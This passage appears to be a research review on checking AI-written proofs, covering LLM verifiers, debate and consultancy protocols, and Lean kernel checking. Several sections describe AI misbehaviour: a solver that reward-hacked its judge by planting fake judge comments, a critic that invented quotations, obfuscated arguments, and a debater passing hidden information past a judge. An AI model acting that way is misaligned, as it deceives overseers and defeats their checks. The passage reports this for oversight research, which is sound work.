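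Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on these steps. The best, GPT-5, scored 87%, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. The weaker verifiers failed by accepting nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught only 10% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that a step is correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

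Reasoning at length raised the score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 60 to 71 on a scale that penalises verifiers for accepting or rejecting too freely. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the same model left the score about the same. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many rushed readings can't replace a careful one because a verifier has to work through a proof in order.

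They also compared the share of steps each model got right as a solver with the share it judged accurately when checking its own solutions. The second share was usually higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that accepted every step without checking would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right, making the two shares equal.

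The expert annotators also missed errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined the benchmark and found that 5 of the 42 solutions marked as fully correct were invalid, which another expert confirmed. One of these solutions included the claim that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, the pieces must be parallel strips. A wide rectangle on top of two narrower ones, side by side, is a counterexample that is simple to draw, but the original annotators missed it and it was not caught in three rounds of review.

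### Writing out the details of every step

A verifier might catch more of the wrong steps that read smoothly if it had to fill in what each step leaves out. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that works this way. For each step, the agent writes a more detailed derivation and lists which facts come from the proof itself, which come from outside sources, and which are routine. It may mark a step as verified only if every outside theorem used has a proof or a precise source and the theorem's conditions hold. To mark a step as flawed, it must name a specific false statement or invalid inference and confirm the error on a second look. It rejects the proof if it makes no progress on the remaining steps in five consecutive attempts.

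Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research-level questions for AI systems. To get credit for an invalid proof, a verifier had to reject it and identify a step that was wrong. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
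| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Codex 5.4, detailed derivations | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The agent was the only method that rejected every invalid proof, including one that all the others accepted in every run. That proof looked rigorous, but its mathematics was incorrect and unfamiliar to the model. Reading one sentence at a time gave the same total score as the agent, 18 out of 21, so the detailed derivations may only have made the verifier stricter. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to establish a low false-pass rate, because a verifier that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would reject ten in a row about 6% of the time.

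The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all depended on unstated conventions. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated conditions allowed to be zero. Experts in the field assume these entries are positive. The third assumed that a group was linear, and the agent accepted it after Sun supplied the problem's original conditions and a reference solution. The missing information wasn't in the text of these proofs, so reading them more carefully would not have helped.

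The First Proof problems are public, so a model's training data may have included discussions of them. Sun discarded runs with references to the project in their logs, but this can't rule out the influence of earlier training. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that earlier exposure helped it.

### Rewriting a proof as self-contained parts

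Barkallah and colleagues use the structure of formal proofs without the formal language. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary prose. No module may depend, even indirectly, on its own conclusion. A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another step filters out trivial objections and decides which errors count. The modules stay short however long the proof is, so the verifier never has to process the whole argument at once.

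In a solution to a problem from the 2024 IMO, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a nonzero number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which is false for the set {1, −2}. In the rewritten proof, the verifier had the earlier result and the lemma side by side, and it flagged the invalid inference.

On Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini, this rewriting method and a direct reading of the proof each found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs, but rewriting produced 28% fewer false alarms. The difference was larger on research papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected errors, 109 in all. Rewriting found more of these errors than direct reading, but both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. The verifiers also reported several other errors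 per paper, some of which may be real, since the authors had disclosed only the errors they knew about.

A smaller test used 16 proofs from First Proof's second round, in which referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the new method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for direct reading, at about the same rate of false alarms. Further runs raised the figure to 71%, leaving about seven errors unfound. In May 2025, according to *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the best model tested on published papers found 21% of the known errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were known ones. The papers were different, but progress has clearly been fast.

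A rewritten proof may not match the original. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the two and repair differences, though it can miss some. Rewriting can also fail outright. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, used open models to rewrite solutions as a series of justified steps, which judges then certified or declined to certify. Of 88 problems in a diagnostic sample, 52 ended in an invalid rewrite that never reached a judge.

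Certified answers matched the answer key more often, by 31 percentage points on science questions and 46 on competition mathematics, but the system certified only 35% of the science attempts and 21% of the mathematics attempts. A simpler method, which generated the same amount of text and chose answers by how well repeated samples agreed, was right on 82.9% of the answers it kept, compared with 87.6% for certification, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A correct answer also did not guarantee a sound proof, since outside models accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified arguments. Those models' judgments are unreliable, however, because pairs of open-weight models agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict.

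### How many reviews a valid proof takes

None of these methods is reliable enough to replace an expert, but an imperfect verifier can still save experts from reading proofs that are clearly wrong. Nie and colleagues consider the case where AI systems produce many candidate proofs of hard results, few of them valid, and experts have to read whatever the verifier passes. Accuracy is a poor target for this verifier because, if 2% of the candidates are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is 98% accurate but loses every valid proof.

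They instead measure the true negative rate (TNR) and the false negative rate (FNR). TNR is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, or one minus the false-pass rate. FNR is another name for the false-rejection rate. One-sided verification means maximizing TNR while keeping FNR below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

The number of expert reviews follows from these rates. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid. The verifier then passes a fraction p(1 − FNR) of all candidates that are valid, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are invalid. The experts review both groups, so dividing the total by the first group gives

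reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the review of the valid proof, and the rest are reviews of invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, the whole expression is the reciprocal of the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, so FNR is 5%. If TNR is 40%, 588 of the 980 invalid proofs pass, and experts must review 607 proofs to find 19 valid ones, or about 32 reviews per valid proof. Raising TNR to 70% lets 294 invalid proofs pass and reduces this to about 16. Reducing FNR to zero at that point would save less than one more review per valid proof. Almost all the savings therefore come from raising TNR, and the purpose of limiting FNR is to protect rare discoveries.

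The formula assumes that every review takes the same amount of time. But the invalid proofs that pass are likely to have the subtlest errors, so an expert may need longer to reject one of them than to reject an average invalid proof.

### Proposing an error and confirming it

Nie and colleagues tested whether a verifier improves when it judges each proof many times and the votes are counted. They used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model, on a set of Putnam problems. With the share of valid proofs rejected (FNR) limited to 5%, the share of invalid proofs rejected (TNR) was 41% with 16 votes and 40% with 64. More votes only give a better estimate of how often the model rejects each proof. If it rejects a terse but valid proof 60% of the time and a smooth but invalid one 40% of the time, extra votes make the invalid proof more likely to score higher.

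A stricter rule, used in the software *pverify*, rejects a proof if any of several checks reports an error. This catches more errors but also increases the share of correct proofs rejected (the FNR). In Nie and colleagues' tests, the rule's FNR exceeded even a 10% limit on two of the three test sets.

Their own method, OSVerify, uses a proposer to find possible errors and a validator to check them, because confirming a particular error should be easier than finding one. Paul Christiano made the same argument about security holes in code. The proposer first reads the whole proof and lists possible errors. It then divides the proof into two parts, divides each of those into two again, and searches each part with the full text still available. It is designed to miss as few errors as possible, so it raises many false alarms. The validator considers each proposed error separately and labels it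 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any proposed error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

Proposed errors need to be confirmed. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors flagged by an AI judge and confirmed 26. For the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer published one and objected that the proof omitted a case the problem didn't require. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection that reviewers later withdrew because the software that extracted text from the manuscript's PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

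Nie and colleagues used AUROC to test whether confirming a proposed error is easier than judging a whole proof. For whole proofs, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid proof gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On research-level proofs from First Proof, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether specific proposed errors were substantial.

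The two figures are measured on different items. The second covers only proposed errors, so it leaves out invalid proofs in which the proposer found no real error. Its labels also came from a stronger AI model instead of experts. The share of invalid proofs that the whole system rejects is a better measure. The table gives this share, the true negative rate (TNR), for gpt-oss-120b, with the share of valid proofs wrongly rejected, the false negative rate (FNR), limited to 5%.

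| Test set | Voting on whole proofs | Proposing and confirming | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On the Putnam problems, the share of invalid proofs left for experts fell from about 62% to 30%, a relative reduction of 52%. The average reduction across the three test sets was 46%. Nie and colleagues then trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label, and the average reduction rose to 57%. The untrained method also beat voting when both used the same amount of computation, so its gain doesn't come only from running the model more.

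The validator can also filter other verifiers' objections. Applied to Barkallah and colleagues' method on Hard2Verify, it raised TNR from 90% to 94% with FNR limited to 5%. With no false rejections allowed, it raised TNR from zero to 93%. TNR was zero without the validator because even the strictest threshold rejected at least one valid proof.

### Eleven OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, this time with leading commercial models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected.

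This is impressive, but it also makes "invalid" harder to define. A filter that rejected every paper with a real, nontrivial mistake would have discarded 11 papers whose main results were right. Whether a gap is minor or substantial depends on what the proof is for, so the validator's instructions vary. It is told to accept an expert-level sketch with a coherent route to the result for First Proof, but to reject a solution that omits a nontrivial argument the result needs for Hard2Verify.

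In another trial, OSVerify checked candidate proofs for a system that attempts open problems. The two systems together proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several areas of number theory and geometry, and experts confirmed the proofs. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that the method can find errors that matter to mathematicians, but they don't give a false-pass rate because nobody counted the errors it missed.

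### Weak models, small test sets and errors nobody proposes

The cuts of 46% and 57% come from a deliberately weak verifier. Nie and colleagues chose it because newer models might solve the test problems directly, and they wanted to imitate research problems that a model can't solve. But a weak model reading solutions to Putnam problems may not behave like a strong model reading research papers. The somewhat stronger gpt-5-mini was better at voting, and the same kind of calculation gave an average cut of only about 35% for it.

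Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data. For each method, they kept the threshold that rejected the most invalid proofs within the limit on FNR. Someone using the method on new proofs can't do this. In a fairer test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target FNR of 5%, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because no vote threshold met the target. OSVerify therefore keeps its advantage, at least when the valid proofs used to set the threshold resemble the new ones.

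A verifier could also do well on the Putnam problems partly by recognising the style of official solutions, because all the valid proofs are official solutions and AI models wrote all the invalid ones. Training could increase this reliance on style if it used similar material, and the trained validator did improve far more on the Putnam problems than on the other two sets. Those sets have only 37 and 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit allows just one false rejection in each. A verifier that wrongly rejects one of 35 valid proofs could have a true FNR as high as about 13%.

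A validator can only confirm errors that the proposer raises. On Hard2Verify, even the untrained validator confirmed errors in nearly every invalid proof where the proposer had found a real one, but about 15% of the invalid proofs still passed. On First Proof, relaxing the limit on FNR from 5% to 10% hardly changed the trained system's TNR, which stayed near 62%, so the proposer had probably found nothing substantial in most of the invalid proofs that still passed. Most of the gain from searching smaller pieces came from the first two rounds of splitting. The proposer and the untrained validator are also the same model, so they probably miss some of the same errors.

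## Trials of questioning and debate before a weaker judge

A search for errors fails when the model searching proposes none. One remedy is to have a rival argue against the author of an answer and to reward the rival for persuading the verifier, whom researchers call the judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. In most trials, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't simply trust it.

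### A rival who points to the flaw

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. If a debater makes a false claim, the opponent may point to the exact place where it fails, and the judge has to check only that place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one model reviewing a large change that another model made to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model that wrote the code traces through the function, the reviewer disputes a single call to a library, and the two end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. If each round halves the disputed part, twenty rounds are enough to narrow a million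 steps to one.

Debate also works for tasks that depend on an oracle, where single-prover proofs fail in general, because the judge can put the disputed question to the oracle. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a protocol for oracles whose answers vary between consultations. At each step, the prover states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and a random number that neither debater controls determines the bit. The opponent can stop at any step and dispute the estimate, and the judge then samples the oracle for that step alone. The constants are far from practical. Even for a result that is no more sensitive to the oracle than a single consultation is, the formula requires more than ten million samples.

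The argument depends on one debater being honest and about as able as the other. If both debaters gain from the same error, or the honest one can't find it, nobody disputes the false step and the judge accepts it. Even a debate that ends in a correct verdict can convey other information to the judge. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can adjust many estimates by amounts too small to dispute, and so pass the judge information about an unrelated matter while still winning.

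### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments with human debaters and judges. They found that an honest debater can know an argument is wrong without being able to say where, and called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with 600 digits is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these subclaims are true and one is false. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but to find the false subclaim they would have to factor the number, which is practically impossible. The honest debater can only guess a range, which the dishonest one then divides into ten more. If the factor is equally likely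 to be in any of the ranges, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly in all six of the first six rounds. After a wrong guess, every remaining subclaim is true, and the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

The judge can't just side with whoever says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct proof. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell the two cases apart in the factoring example, since factoring is known to be hard, but they found no reliable difference for the physics questions in their experiments, such as one about icebergs. To build a flawed argument whose errors are hard to find, a debater repeatedly picks a natural-sounding subclaim that has about an even chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. After many such choices, the debater has plausible false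 statements to build on but doesn't know which ones they are.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a debate's outcome only when the argument is short enough for random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to overturn it. Random spot checks work under much the same conditions and don't require an opposing debater.

### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

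Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, no longer requires the honest side to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, debates Bob, who only estimates probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
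3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A trusted random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the protocol works out what this implies for the question above. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate continues there with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

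In the factoring example, Bob has run the quick test, so he thinks there is almost no chance that the number is prime. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice could pick one and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the factor is.

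The honest prover now faces a difficulty, because Bob can also doubt the steps of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies is just enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, one false subclaim in a random place overturns it, so ρ is 10, the worst value possible with ten subclaims. The 2025 version of the paper had a definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error.

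If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, her expected reward exceeds a known threshold whatever Bob does. Without stability, that guarantee disappears, and the protocol rejects some true claims that have only unstable arguments. Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice below the threshold, so the protocol doesn't reward false claims.

The theorem does not yet provide a usable procedure. Bob's effort grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The threshold also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of splitting, it is about a four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the last round, and a difference that small would be very hard to detect in noisy training.

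### Judges who could not read the story

The early trials needed a judge weaker than the debaters, and usually created one by hiding information. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters, many from a university debate team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with language models as debaters. Each question had two possible answers.

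| Trial | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in judges' mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument, which a better debater might find. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. But when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4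 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy.

These results probably overstate how much debate helps, because a judge who can't read the story benefits greatly just from seeing the right passage, and two opponents with verified quotations are likely to produce it. The baseline also uses an assistant that argues for the wrong answer half of the time, which few real assistants do. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable model that hadn't been told to mislead them. The people did much better than they did alone, and also better than the model.

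### Judges who see the same evidence

Debate has a smaller advantage when no information is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had an assigned side. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

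They also let the stronger model choose its side, which is closer to ordinary use, where a model defends an answer it has picked itself. Consultants then convinced the judge as often when they chose the wrong answer as when they chose the right one. With debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Whether the side is chosen or assigned may matter, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that a model persuades better when it argues for the side it would have chosen.

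In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model choose an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and let a critic agree or disagree with it. For three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weights recognising correct and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, which has no critic. The judge's false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

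On the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judges stopped checking the answers themselves. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the answer in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate, though five pairings are too few to establish the rule. On the three pairings that improved, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94% of the time, so one independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

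People's prior beliefs add another difficulty. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recorded human judges' beliefs before GPT-4o debaters, citing sources, argued over disputed factual claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific topics, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

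The rise after debate is statistically significant, but random guessing could account for part of it. There were two possible answers, so judges who started at 41% would have risen to 50% by answering at random. Judges gave 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts after the debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

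Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that change was not significant. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. A debate supplies arguments for both sides, so a judge that favours one side can pick the arguments that support that side.

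### Training models to win debates

Most trials use fixed models, but the original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one version, the judge rewarded solutions directly. In the other, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell.

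Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or another participant. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody would know to stop training before accuracy fell.

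Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's messages. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The game rewards the critic more for attacking a correct solution than for confirming it, and instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect. Before a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. A rebuttal by the solver partly corrected this, so rebuttals can help when the judge is weak and the critic makes false claims, although they added almost nothing in the trial by Elasky and colleagues.

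### Whether smaller pieces are easier to judge

Debate ends with a small question that the judge has to answer correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that such proposals assume one person can answer it, although experts may disagree even about some small questions, such as how much weight one experiment deserves. Splitting a task still helps if its parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether they are in difficult research.

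Zhang and colleagues cite factored-evaluation experiments that Saunders and colleagues ran in 2020, in which judges each saw one step of an argument and their combined verdicts were unreliable. Debate needs a verdict on only one step, so small errors don't add up over a long argument. But a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards a step that the judge is likely to get wrong.

Explanations don't always help either. A language model's explanations led fact-checkers to accept convincing errors. The explanation and the error came from the same source, as they do in a consultancy, and nobody was assigned to point out what was missing.

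### A weaker model questions a stronger one

Most users see only one model's answer, so consultancy remains the more common situation. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which one language model, the verifier, questions another, the prover. The prover gives an answer and a few supporting subclaims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim. This can continue for up to 12 rounds, and the prover can change its answer along the way. They treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

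The trials used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table counts an answer as accepted only if it never changed.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 94% |
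| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 98% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 97% |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 15% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 37% | 59% |

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance was about 12 for the GPT pair on GPQA and 4.5 for Sonnet and Haiku. On HLE, the ratio for Sonnet and Haiku dropped to 0.8, so an acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence of an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood. The ratio on the same questions was still 2 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger pair.

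A high share of correct answers among those accepted doesn't show that the questioning worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first answers on GPQA were right 96% of the time, so the share among accepted answers was only about one percentage point higher. Results also differed between runs. *Trust but Verify* reports a run with Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA in which 77% of the answers were accepted unchanged and 84% of those were correct. In the run above, 55% were accepted and 94% of those were correct. Each pair combines a different prover with a different verifier, so comparing pairs can't separate the two models' contributions.

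In two stress tests on GPQA, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%) in the first test. In the second, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than in the ordinary run, where Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's own wrong answers, though there were only 47 of these.

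This is likely because the stress tests covered every question, including many that Haiku could answer itself, while Sonnet's own mistakes came on questions that were hard for Sonnet and probably harder for Haiku. A verifier that rarely accepts planted errors may therefore accept a stronger model's own mistakes more often.

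## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics in 2026

Language models that judge an argument by reading it tend to miss more errors as the generator gets stronger. An exact check avoids this because it applies fixed rules, regardless of how convincing the argument is. In 2026 AI systems wrote many proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. These proofs are good evidence of how exact checking works in practice and what can still go wrong.

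### What the Lean kernel certifies

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check proofs. Every statement in Lean is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel confirms that applying this function to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and it rejects any attempt to apply the function to a proof of something else. People and AI models usually write short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into proof objects. Those parts don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

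A proof that passes the kernel's check establishes its formal statement, even if no person could read the proof. Human readers get tired over a long argument, but a kernel that never accepts a wrong step is as reliable on a billion steps as on one. Because such a kernel rejects every wrong proof, a model can also try thousands of proofs of the same statement and safely keep the first that passes.

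This assumes that Lean's rules don't contradict each other. Earlier work showed that they are consistent if and only if standard set theory, extended to assume that certain very large infinite sets exist, is also consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean and this extended set theory also agree on which statements of second-order arithmetic, those about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, are provable. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in either system, so the practical risks lie elsewhere.

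### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena:

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

His example of a mismatch is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

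A misstatement can also make a theorem too easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the smallest period N of an object W. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period, but zero counted as a period of everything, so the conditions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. In Buzzard's example, including zero made the statement impossible to prove. Making a statement trivial is much more dangerous because Lean accepts the proof.

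Reading the statement can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. These include definitions of the exceptional groups, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since most mistakes in the list of groups would make the classification false and so impossible to prove. But the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that leaves the statement true but easier to prove.

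Compiling a proof mostly takes computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove, for instance because a file changes the meaning of a symbol or adds the conclusion as an axiom. A program called comparator guards against this. According to Lean's reference manual, someone first writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do, and exports the result as plain data. It then runs this data through the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement.

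### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple operation on whole numbers. The disproof was false, but the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

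The bug was in the code for a complicated kind of data type. The kernel dropped some of the type's parameters before checking them, so an invalid expression in those parameters could go undetected. Lean's normal input system would have caught the expression, but Kumar's code bypassed it. According to Lean's release notes for the fix, Comparator did not protect against the bug either.

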